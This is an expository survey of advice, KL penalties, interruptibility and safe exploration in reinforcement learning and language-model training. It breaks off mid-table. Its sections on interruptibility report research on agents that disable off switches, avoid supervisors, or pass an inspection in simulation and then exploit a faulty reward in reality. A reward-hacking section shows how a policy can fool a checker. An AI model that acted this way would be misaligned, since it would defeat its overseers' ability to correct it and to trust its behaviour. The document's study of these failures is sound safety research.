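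This reading explains why designers want the shifted optimum. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among texts that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with perfect reward and exploration. In go/stay, the aim is to always choose the best action, but a language model that always wrote the same text would be of little use.

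Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. Methods that minimise a different divergence give comparable results, even though no reward function can reproduce them, while maximising reward without a divergence leads to collapse. They also note that the extra reward contains log π, so unlike an ordinary reward it changes whenever the policy does. The argument is good evidence about where the penalty comes from, but the reinforcement learning and Bayesian descriptions have the same optimum. If the reward model is wrong, Bayes' rule updates the earlier model on false evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they took the reward model as given and that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as α.

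It is also unclear how close trained models get to the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. It cites Gao and colleagues, who found that, at the same distance, a penalty raised the reward the model was trained on but not the true reward.

### What the penalty does when the reward is faulty

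The penalty is supposed to keep a model from exploiting mistakes in its reward, which is called reward hacking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual reason: the reward model learned from texts like those the earlier model produces, so it is more reliable on such texts.

This protection keeps two outputs with the same reward in the ratio they had under the reference, because the formula's exponential factor is the same for both. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives this result for groups of outcomes with equal reward. Suppose a program gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, and the reference model answers correctly 10 per cent of the time and fools the checker 0.1 per cent of the time. The penalised optimum keeps correct answers 100 times as common as deceptive ones. Without the penalty, any mixture of the two would score equally well.

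On a harder problem, the same ratio can favour hacking. If the reference is correct 0.01 per cent of the time and fools the checker 0.1 per cent of the time, then at α = 0.1 the optimal model fools it in about 87 per cent of its answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty bounds how much the policy changes, "not the direction of that change". Its guarantee that hacking is unlikely requires both a reference that rarely hacks and a tight bound on the divergence.

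The penalty also preserves some faults of the reference model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the reference model has any chance of producing a bad output, so does the policy that maximises the penalised return. Training that lowers the chance below that policy's level must give up some penalised return.

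*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the penalty on an eight-billion-parameter model whose rewards came from another language model acting as judge. The test compared penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with no penalty. Reward hacking was similar in every case, as measured by a stronger judge that took no part in the training. The test used one judge and one starting model, and it leaves open whether a much larger weight would have prevented the hacking, though with less learning. Some developers omitted the penalty in 2025, including the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

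### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

In a comment on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of Korbak's argument, one reader defended the penalty by arguing that if the earlier model is a good predictor, staying close to it amounts to extracting a particular conditional distribution from it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) disputes the basis of this defence. The reference is a model that predicts the people whose behaviour designers trust, not the people themselves, and a careful predictor gives some probability to things those people would never do.

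Suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button, but the model is uncertain and gives pressing it a probability of 0.001. An agent can then press it once in a thousand turns with no penalty, or press it with certainty for a penalty of 6.9α. Both policies have infinite divergence from the person's actual policy. Training makes the model give high probability to what people do, but does not ensure that it gives low probability to everything else.

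The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the people's behaviour so far, and any simple event that has never happened, there is a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until the event occurs and then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. Both fit the data equally well. If the second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at most 2^Δ times smaller.

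An agent that waits for the event can therefore switch to near-maximal reward while keeping its total divergence limited. With Δ at 20, the factor is about a million and the divergence is at most about 14. The total does not keep growing, because once the new pattern has begun, the imitator predicts that it will continue. If α is 1 and the switch gains the agent one unit of reward per step, the gain offsets the divergence penalty within 14 steps. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this increases the divergence extremely slowly. Their worry also assumes that near-maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour in the settings they care about.

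They looked for the same pattern in a real model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference. A constant penalty per token had been hard to tune because either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never began to learn. So they gave the agent a fixed total divergence from the reference for each conversation of 256 tokens.

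With a total divergence budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and the teacher's silence made room for many such replies. With a budget of 10, the teacher moved partway towards the same behaviour. Both agents used much of their budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent used little more. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained model's teaching to the budget-20 agent's 89 per cent of the time. In longer conversations with the same budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

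The experiment supports only part of the theory. An agent steered an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely produce, and it incurred little penalty for doing so. But the theorem's reasoning concerns behavior that becomes simple because it is optimal, and the pattern in the experiment, silence, was simple for other reasons. The researchers also judged the systems they used in 2024 too weak to show the full failure, and the sentiment reward was deliberately crude.

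Their proposed remedy deliberately uses priors of zero. A pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, its prior is 0, and the agent cannot take it without an infinite penalty. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the set includes the true description of the trusted people, the agent is at least as close to those people as it is to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build such an imitator. An agent that relies on one also gives up any strategy, good or bad, that a plausible hypothesis rules out.

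## When the environment's best policy can still be learned

Keeping advice out of the reward does not guarantee that the agent will learn the best policy. The agent must also keep trying every action that could matter, including those the advisor discourages. Its learning rule must account for the advisor's influence on the actions it learns from. Finally, the advice's influence on the agent's choices must fade, or at least become too weak to override correct values.

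### The standard conditions for Q-learning and Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, list the assumptions behind the usual proofs. The task has finitely many states and actions, rewards stay within fixed limits, and the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. (The go/stay task meets the last requirement if a new episode begins whenever one ends.) For each action in each state, the learning rates must also satisfy

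Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞,

where the sums run over all updates. The first requirement prevents a bad starting estimate from surviving. Suppose the go/stay agent starts with Q(go) = 0 and uses learning rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to only 1. However often it goes, Q(go) never passes 7.2. The second requirement makes the rates shrink fast enough for random variation in the rewards to average out. A rate of 1/n on the nth try of an action satisfies both. A constant rate fails the second, but this does no harm in go/stay because the rewards there are fixed.

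Under these assumptions, Q-learning's values converge to Q\* if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, whether the agent, the advisor or chance selects the actions. For Sarsa's values to converge to Q\*, the agent's behaviour must also become greedy, meaning that the probability of taking the highest-valued action approaches 1. Researchers call the combined condition "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE.

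An agent can meet both conditions of GLIE if its exploration fades slowly. If it acts at random with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state, the expected number of random actions there grows without limit as visits continue. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the expected number stays finite, and a go/stay agent that otherwise always stays has a 36 per cent chance of never going.

### How advice breaks each condition

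A go/stay agent with a strong bias towards staying and no random exploration never tries "go", so its value for going never changes.

A little random exploration solves this problem if the random actions bypass the bias. But Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, point out that an ε-greedy agent may fail to explore when a supervisor can change its actions before they take effect. If the supervisor turns every "go" into "stay", the agent won't learn the value of going, however often it chooses "go".

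Orseau and Armstrong therefore make the override random, using a rule of the same form as control sharing. The probability of an override approaches 1, but slowly. In one of their schedules, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state and escapes the override with probability 1/√n. Both happen together with probability 1/n, which is just enough for infinite coverage. Over a million visits to the go/stay state, however, exploration would lead the agent to go only about seven times on average.

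The learning rule can fail even when the agent tries everything. Let the agent follow the advice to stay, except for a 5 per cent chance of "go" on each turn. Q-learning still gives going a value of 10 and staying a value of 9. Sarsa allows for the advice on later turns, so its value for staying solves

q = 0.9 × (0.95q + 0.05 × 10),

which gives about 3.1. Going still has the higher value, so the agent will go as soon as the advisor lets it.

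The low value does harm if the agent has an earlier choice. Suppose it can quit for a reward of 5 or walk through a door to the go/stay state for no immediate reward. A Q-learning agent values the door at 0.9 × 10 = 9. A Sarsa agent values the state behind the door at 0.95 × 3.1 + 0.05 × 10, or about 3.45, and the door at 0.9 times that, or about 3.1, so it quits. If the advice then ends, the agent keeps quitting until it has explored the door often enough to correct its values.

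The last condition is that the advice must stop overriding correct values, but the bonus does not have to reach zero. In a task with finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one, and a bonus below that gap can't change which action the agent prefers. Designers rarely know this gap, so methods such as PIES reduce the bonus to zero. In Advise, by contrast, the bias grows if an advisor keeps repeating a wrong label.

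Fading advice also solves Sarsa's problem. Langlois and Everitt prove that, for any update whose rule for choosing the next action converges, the values converge to those of the final rule, provided that a consistent set of values exists for it. In control sharing with β falling to zero and GLIE exploration, the final rule is greedy, so Sarsa converges to Q\*.

If the advice never fades, a consistent set of values may not exist. This is why a Sarsa agent with a permanent bonus of 2 for staying never settles. Whichever action it plans to take next, the resulting values favour the other one.

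### What agents come to prefer when someone overrides them

An agent that learns the value of its advised behaviour may also learn to avoid its advisor. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it has a reason to stay inside even though its designers prefer the outdoor work.

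"Safely Interruptible Agents" aims for an agent that learns to act as if no one will ever interrupt it again, a property it calls safe interruptibility. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property under the standard conditions, provided the agent still tries every action infinitely often.

Sarsa can fail to learn the environment's best policy when a supervisor interrupts it, as a small counterexample shows. One route earns 1 per step but passes through a state where the supervisor can force an action that earns 0. Another earns 0.9 per step and avoids the supervisor. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first route is worth 2 without interruptions and the second is worth 1.8. If the supervisor steps in on at least half of the visits, the first route is worth less than 1.75 to an agent that takes the interruptions into account, as Sarsa does. Sarsa therefore settles on the second route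 and never meets the supervisor again.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change to its update, which draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that the supervisor forced. Langlois and Everitt extend this idea to almost any change to an agent's actions. They call the repaired version Virtual Sarsa and the ordinary one Empirical Sarsa. They also test evolution strategies, which vary the policy's parameters in search of a higher total reward and keep no action values.

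An agent can respond to a supervisor in two ways. It can steer towards states where the supervisor has less control, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to intervene, for example by behaving well only during inspections. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have no incentive to do either. Empirical Sarsa has only the first incentive, because its values account for overrides on later turns but not for an override of the current action. Evolution strategies have both incentives, because they respond to anything that affects the total reward.

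Langlois and Everitt built a small task to separate these cases. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, but ends up in the other one 10 per cent of the time. In either place, it can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward to get 1 more. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort, and the agent loses 3. All 100 training runs gave the same choices. The last column follows from the rules of the task.

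| Learner | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by passing the inspection and then exploiting the faulty reward in reality. Empirical Sarsa moved to the simulation, where no one could stop it. Q-learning earned the least because the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt nevertheless consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four, because their behaviour makes the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

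The same indifference can be a weakness. In a second task, the agent could disable an off switch that might otherwise halt it. In a third, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite in both tasks. How an agent responds depends on which next action its update uses. Whether the method is on-policy or off-policy does not predict the response, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

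Whether the agent can still learn the environment's best policy also depends on which action the program records. Suppose an advisor turns half of the agent's "go" choices into "stay". If the program records the action that took place, Q-learning gives going a value of 10. If it records the agent's choice, the value solves g = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9g, which gives 9.09, and the agent learns as if the advisor's interference were part of the task. Langlois and Everitt suggest deliberately recording the agent's choice when the agent should avoid whatever changes its actions, such as the whisky.

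The choice between Q-learning and Sarsa should depend on how long the advice will last. In the task with the door, the Q-learning agent walks through as if it could go at once. While the advisor makes it stay 95 per cent of the time, walking through is worth only 3.1. The Sarsa agent takes the alternative, which is worth 5. Sarsa is therefore better if the advisor is permanent, but it also learns to avoid a temporary advisor. If the advisor chooses well, Sarsa instead raises the value of states where the advisor takes over, so the agent may come to rely on help that will later end.

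### Language-model guidance of a soft actor-critic

Convergence proofs become harder to apply when the agent uses neural networks. In *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) claim that one such method, soft actor-critic (SAC), still converges when language models advise the agent. SAC is an off-policy actor-critic method that rewards the agent for acting unpredictably as well as for doing the task, so its optimal policy is the one that maximizes the two combined. In their version, GuidedSAC, one language model examines a replay of the agent's recent behaviour and decides whether to intervene. A second writes a short program that adjusts or replaces the agent's actions.

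The agent's own policy is π. Its behaviour with guidance is π̃, which follows the guide in some states and π in the rest. The proof has three steps.

- The first lemma concerns the critic. If the critic repeatedly updates every value using a next action drawn from π̃, its values converge to those of π̃, because each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ.
- The second lemma concerns the actor. If the actor shifts towards the actions that are most valuable under π̃, the new policy does at least as well as π̃ in every state.
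- The theorem adds the assumption that π̃ does at least as well as π in every state. Each new policy is then at least as good as the previous one, and since the values cannot rise for ever, the policy converges to the best one.

The final step needs a further argument, because values can rise towards a limit below the optimum. The conclusion follows if the critic is exact and the actor can represent any policy, because a policy that no such update can improve is already optimal.

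The theorem depends mostly on its assumption about π̃. Ma and colleagues write that one can "freely guide the behavior policy using any intervention policy", but their theorem does not allow this. They defend the assumption by saying that the guide can choose not to intervene whenever the agent is doing well enough. To apply that rule reliably, the guide would have to know the value of both policies in every state, but the language model can judge only from a replay. The assumption also becomes stricter as the agent improves. Once π is the best policy, any guidance that lowers its return violates the assumption, so the theorem implicitly requires imperfect guidance to end.

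A guide that is better than the agent can still make the combined behaviour worse. Ma and colleagues argue that guidance speeds up learning if the guide's policy is worth more than the agent's in the states where the guide intervenes. Suppose the agent can take 5 at once or enter a room where it can collect 10 on the next step. The guide's policy is to enter and collect the 10, which is worth 9 at the entrance. The agent's policy is to take the 5, and to leave with nothing if it is ever in the room. If the guide intervenes only at the entrance, it sends the agent into the room and the agent earns nothing. The guide would have to keep control until it had collected the 10.

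The program that Ma and colleagues ran also uses a different update from the one in the first lemma. It stores guided and unguided steps together in a replay buffer, but it draws the next action for the critic's update from π, not π̃, so it estimates the value of the agent's own policy, much as Virtual Sarsa does. In go/stay with a 95 per cent chance of staying, and ignoring the reward for unpredictability, the lemma's update gives staying a value of 3.1, while the program's update gives it 9 once the agent's own policy is to go. The program's update should help the agent recover from bad guidance, but the lemma does not describe that update.

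The ordinary theory of SAC could fill this gap if the critic were accurate for every action, but a replay buffer contains only the actions that the agent has taken. Where the guide has replaced the agent's choices, the critic must estimate the value of those choices without data on their results. The actor moves towards the highest estimates, so it tends to select actions whose value the critic overestimates. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the values of others, so a round of updates is no longer guaranteed to reduce the largest error. GuidedSAC may still converge in practice, but the proof does not establish that it does.

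The experiments show that short periods of good guidance can help. In a continuous version of mountain car, plain SAC learned to stand still to save effort. SAC with an exploration bonus first found a way up the hill after about 80,000 steps. GuidedSAC received guidance from step 50,000 to step 53,000 and immediately began to earn high rewards. When Ma and colleagues varied the timing by hand, early guidance of moderate length worked best. Very short guidance left too few guided steps in the buffer to have much effect, and very long guidance kept the agent from finding better solutions. They did not test a deliberately misleading guide, so the results provide little evidence about recovery from bad advice.

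Ma and colleagues also explain why they did not use a policy-gradient method. Such a method learns from how the probability of each action depends on the agent's parameters. When the guide alone chooses the action, that probability does not depend on the agent's parameters, so the policy learns nothing from that step. The agent can then remain unreliable in the states where the guide intervenes most often. A common remedy is to add a training term that rewards the policy for imitating the guide, which makes the advice part of the training objective.

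### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

Under the standard conditions, the agent can recover from any mistake. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies tasks with traps, which are states that cause a loss no later behaviour can make up. In the simplest case, one action earns a reward of 1 per turn for as long as the agent repeats it, and the other leads to a state where the reward is always 0. A second task swaps the effects of the two actions. Without help, an agent that does not know which task it faces cannot be sure of doing well in both. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

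Exploration now puts the agent at risk. With ε at 0.1, an ε-greedy agent takes the fatal action at random on 5 per cent of its turns, so its chance of avoiding the trap for 100 turns is less than 1 per cent. Kosoy notes that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. The coverage condition requires the agent to try each action infinitely often, but without a reset it can enter the trap only once.

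Some definitions of success don't count this damage. Orseau and Armstrong extend safe interruptibility to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, including those with traps. They compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. Plaut and colleagues object to this kind of standard because it counts an agent in a trap as optimal, since nothing the agent does there makes any difference.

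Advice on actions also has an advantage over added reward when the environment contains traps. An agent that learns by trial and error receives a penalty only after it has taken the fatal action, when what it learns can help only if it applies to other states. An advisor who acts for the agent, or blocks the action, can prevent the first mistake. Action biasing protects an ε-greedy agent only partly, because it influences the agent's greedy choices but not its random ones.

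Blocking also has a drawback, because the agent never learns where the blocked action leads. Suppose every safe step gives a reward of -1 and the agent starts with a value of 0 for an untried, fatal action. The safe actions soon have negative values, so the fatal one looks best. The agent then attempts it on every greedy turn, and the advisor blocks it. If the advisor leaves, the agent will take the fatal action the next time it attempts it. So either the agent has to learn from the advisor's interventions or the advisor has to stay.

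In Kosoy's method, the agent can either choose an action itself on each turn or delegate the turn to an advisor and learn from what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-run action. It doesn't have to be good at the task, and in a task without traps it can even act at random.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the task and the advisor. At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. In the pair of tasks with swapped actions, one delegation is enough, because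 the advisor takes the safe action and so rules out the hypothesis under which that action is fatal.

Kosoy bounds both the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy, and the number of times it delegates. If the agent's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on total regret grows about 1,000-fold and the bound on delegations about 10-fold. So as the horizon grows, the average loss per step falls towards zero and the agent needs help less and less often. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, and the agent's list must include the true description of the task and advisor.

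Plaut and colleagues remove the limit on the number of states. Their agent starts with no knowledge of the task, may never see the same state twice, and cannot reset. It can ask a mentor what the mentor would do in the current state. The agent assumes that what it learns in one state carries over to similar states, but less reliably as the similarity falls. It asks for help when a state is unlike those it knows. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of questions both go to zero.

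This guarantee is weaker than Kosoy's in one respect. The agent approaches the mentor's performance, so it matches the best policy only if the mentor already does. The bound also weakens as states gain dimensions, growing as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps in n dimensions. Leaving out constant factors, a million steps give a bound of about 32,000 in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten. With a reward of 1 per step, the bound for ten dimensions would allow the agent to lose more than half of the total reward.

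A program can also replace the advisor. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes a shield that learns a second value function to estimate whether the agent could still recover after an action. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the shield takes over and chooses the action with the best prospects of recovery. Designers set the threshold using data on real failures, so they must first collect that data where failure is acceptable, such as in a simulation.

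In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the trigger is instead inside the agent. The agent hands control to a mentor under certain conditions, but usually plans as if it never will. The safety guarantee holds only if the mentors never cause the disaster themselves, even when they take over partway through another policy's actions.

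## How much weight the advice gets

A shield either fully controls the agent's action on a given turn or has no effect on it, but most other uses of advice need a weight. Ideally, good advice would get a large weight while the agent knows little, the weight of bad advice would soon fall to zero, and the designer would not need to know in advance which kind to expect.

### One number with two jobs

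Action biasing adds βH to Q, but the two are on different scales. Q is a sum of discounted rewards, so its size depends on the task, while H has whatever units the advisor uses. The trainer models that Knox and Stone built in 2012 usually gave values between −2 and 2. In one set of experiments, they capped β for action biasing at 100 in mountain car and 200 in cart-pole. For control sharing, where β is a probability, the caps were 2 in mountain car and 1 in cart-pole. A good β may also not work on another version of the same task. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the differences between actions' Q values become ten times larger, so β must also be ten times larger to have the same effect.

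Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with older methods in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, where a win earned 500 points. The older methods needed a number for each label, +r for "right" and −r for "wrong". An r of 100 worked in both games for action biasing. For reward shaping, it worked in Pac-Man, but in Frogger any value above 1 could send the agent into endless loops.

The best r also depended on the advisor. In one test of action biasing in Pac-Man, the advisor labelled half of the agent's actions and was right 80 per cent of the time. With an r of 1,000, the agent learned faster than it did without advice. When the advisor labelled every action but was right only 55 per cent of the time, the same r made learning far slower than without advice, and an r of zero worked best.

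The weight therefore has to both convert units and reflect how much the agent should trust the advisor. Rescaling H to a standard range does neither, because the bonus has to be compared with the action gap, which the agent hasn't learned yet. HAQL avoids the conversion, but its bonus grows to match whatever gap the agent learns.

### Fading on a fixed schedule

A fixed schedule lowers the advice's weight over time, whether or not the advice conflicts with what the agent has learned. The designer must choose in advance how fast the weight falls, and the right speed depends on how good the advice is, as Behboudian and colleagues found when they tuned PIES.

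The weight of the advice also depends on the size of the task. In their versions of action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, Griffith and colleagues kept a separate weight for each action in each state. The weight rose by 1 when the action got a label and fell by 0.001 at all other time steps, so a single label had no more effect after 1,000 steps.

Griffith and colleagues tuned these settings on a 4 by 4 Frogger board and then reused them on a 6 by 6 board with four cars and 33,360 states. Over 50,000 episodes, all three methods performed about the same as an agent with no advice. Griffith and colleagues explain that the weight must fade more slowly in a larger task because the task takes longer to learn. The agent also returns to each state less often. If it visited all 33,360 states equally, it would return to a labelled state after 33,360 steps on average, long after the label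 had stopped having any effect. Advise does not reduce the weight of advice over time, and it still sped up learning on the larger board.

### Raising the weight where someone has just trained

A schedule that starts the weight high and then lowers it suits an advisor who finishes giving advice before the agent begins to learn. Knox and Stone wanted a trainer to be able to step in at any time, so they needed a weight that would rise where the trainer had recently given feedback, stay low elsewhere, and fade after the training stopped.

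Their eligibility module adapts the memory traces with which Sarsa(λ) spreads corrections over recent steps. The program describes each state and action by a list of features, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the agent is close to a particular reference point. Each feature has a trace eᵢ, also between 0 and 1, which records how recently the trainer was active there. The weight is

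β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …),

where c is the highest value that β can take. The fraction is an average of the traces that gives most weight to the features active now. On each step with training, every trace rises by 0.2fᵢ, up to a maximum of 1. On each step without training, the program multiplies every trace by a factor below 1.

Suppose there are two features, and the trainer works for five steps in which the first is 1 and the second is 0. The traces are then 1 and 0. β is 0.9c in a state with features of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.1c in a state with features of 0.1 and 0.9. If the traces shrink by 1 per cent per step, both weights fall to about 37 per cent of these values after 100 steps without training.

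The gradual rise in β lets the trainer see what the agent has already learned and criticise only the bad parts. It also keeps the agent's behaviour steady enough to judge, whereas control sharing can switch abruptly between two policies. But the module tracks how recent the feedback is, not whether it is right, so a trainer who keeps discouraging a good action still pushes β towards its limit.

In the tests, one of the researchers trained agents in mountain car and cart-pole, either from the start or after 20 to 25 episodes of unaided learning. Agents with the module tended to earn more reward than plain Sarsa(λ), almost twice as much even in the least clear case. In three of four comparisons, agents did better if they had learned alone before the training. Each condition had only three runs, too few to show statistical significance. The tests show that a trainer can help midway through learning,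 but not that the module is the best way to set the weight, because no agent used a simpler fading rule in the same setting.

Knox and Stone also describe a rule by Sridharan, tested in a simulated ball game, that sets β according to how closely Q and H agree on the best action. The advice gets less weight when they disagree, which protects a competent agent from a poor advisor. But the values of an agent that has just started learning agree with good advice only by luck, so the rule can give good advice little weight when the agent most needs it.

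### An estimate of the advisor's accuracy

Advise replaces the weight with C, the advisor's accuracy. The feedback policy and the agent's own policy are both sets of probabilities, so they are on the same scale and C doesn't change with the size of the rewards or the task. The designer still has to estimate C.

Griffith and colleagues tested how an agent learns when its estimate of the advisor's accuracy, C, is wrong. In the small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a simulated advisor with a true accuracy of 0.8 labelled half of the agent's actions. The agent assumed an accuracy of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. With an estimate of 0.55, it learned about as slowly as an agent with no feedback. This fits the formula, since each net label multiplies the odds by only 1.2 at that estimate, instead of 4 at the true accuracy. Overestimating C at 1.0 sped up learning in both games.

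Setting the estimate of C to 1.0 makes the agent take whichever action has the highest net count. If errors are independent, this is usually a good choice once there are several labels. When a single label is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right 90 per cent of the time and the majority of five 94 per cent. If feedback is rare, one mistaken label can determine which action the agent takes. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can then lead to a suboptimal policy, yet they recommend using the closest overestimate of C.

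That recommendation is risky if an advisor repeats the same mistake. If C is estimated at 0.95, five net "right" labels for a wrong action multiply its odds by about 2.5 million, compared with about 1,000 if C is estimated at 0.8. Griffith and colleagues left estimating C during learning to future work.

### Choosing between advisor and learner as a bandit

The return at the end of an episode is evidence about the advice, but none of the rules so far uses it to set the weight. Satsangi and Behboudian use it in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*. Before each episode, their agent chooses one of the two value functions of PIES, Q or Q_H, and follows it throughout, apart from some random exploration. PIES instead adds the two with a fading weight. The choice is a two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses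 between two slot machines and learns what each pays only by playing it.

Standard bandit rules assume that each machine's average payout stays the same. An ε-greedy rule usually plays the machine with the highest average so far. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus for machines it has tried less often. Both can go wrong here because a learner's returns start low and rise with practice. If the advice is mediocre but works immediately, the advisor starts with the higher average. The rule then keeps choosing the advisor, and the learner's average includes all its early failures.

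Satsangi and Behboudian isolate this problem with two simulated machines. One has a constant average reward of 0.5. The other's reward starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 after each play, up to a limit of 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 or 0.95. With a limit of 0.95, the rising reward passes 0.5 after about 50 plays, but its average takes about 100 plays to do so. While the constant machine has the higher average, an ε-greedy rule with ε set to 0.1 plays the rising machine on only 5 per cent of turns. Reaching 100 plays would therefore take about 2,000 turns, and the experiment lasted 1,000.

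The three rules they propose assume that a learner's returns tend to rise.

Lazy PIES chooses the learner or the advice with equal probability until the average return from the advice falls below the learner's average. It then drops the advice permanently. In the example, the learner would get its 100 plays in about 200 episodes. The designer has no parameters to set, but a few unlucky episodes can eliminate a good advisor.

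Racing PIES also alternates at random, but it waits for stronger evidence. After each play, it trains a small neural network to predict that option's return from the number of times the agent has played it. The network's weights cannot be negative, so its predictions can only rise. The program extends the predicted curve over the remaining episodes and takes the average. An upper bound on the option's future return is the mean of all such forecasts so far, plus

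√(log(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of plays and δ is the allowed chance of error. The lower bound is the average of past returns minus the same amount. The agent drops the advice when its upper bound is below the learner's lower bound, and it never drops the learner.

UCB PIES drops neither option. It plays the one with the highest value of

mean forecast + √(2 log N / n),

where N is the total number of plays. An option whose returns are still rising gets credit for what it may achieve later.

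The forecasts require knowing the total number of episodes in advance, and returns must lie between 0 and 1. The bounds are also less reliable than they look, because they assume successive forecasts are independent, although each network trains on nearly the same data as the one before. They also assume that playing one option doesn't change the other's returns, but following the advice is supposed to help by giving the learner useful experience.

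In a 20 by 20 grid, the agent could earn 100 at a distant goal, and a friendly but limited advisor led it to an easier exit worth 5. The ε-greedy rule kept following this advice. UCB PIES found the better goal almost as quickly as an agent with no advice, and Racing PIES found it later. When an advisor rewarded moves away from the goal, Lazy PIES dropped the advice from the start, while the other two recovered after a short delay. All three learned faster than an unadvised agent when the advice was good. They also did so in cart-pole with advice from a trained agent, where UCB PIES was fastest. Only UCB PIES was tested in the video game Pong, and it needed fewer episodes than an agent learning alone. None of the experiments included ordinary PIES, so they don't show how much these rules gain over a well-chosen schedule.

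### Trusting a language model when it is certain

Another approach takes the weight from the advisor's own uncertainty. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, combine the action probabilities of a language model with those of the agent:

π = (1 − u) π_LM + u π_agent.

Here u is the entropy of the language model's probabilities, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when every action is equally likely. To estimate it, the program runs the model eight times, switching off a random 10 per cent of its units each time, and averages the probabilities. If the runs favour different actions, the average is more spread out, so u rises and the agent's own policy counts for more.

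The weight depends only on the language model, which does not change while the agent learns. Bhatta and colleagues describe a smooth transition from the language model to the agent's policy, but the formula contains nothing that would cause one. Suppose a language model gives "stay" a probability of 0.99 in the go/stay task. Its rescaled entropy is about 0.08, so its advice has a weight of 0.92. Even if the agent learns to always go, the combined policy goes only 9 per cent of the time and earns a return of about 5 instead of 10, and more training cannot improve this.

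The test used a grid world in which the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 50 steps. The language model had learned from 21,500 examples of shortest paths found by a planning program, and it matched the planner's choice 99 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 training episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

| Method | 4 by 4 grid | 8 by 8 grid |
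|---|---|---|
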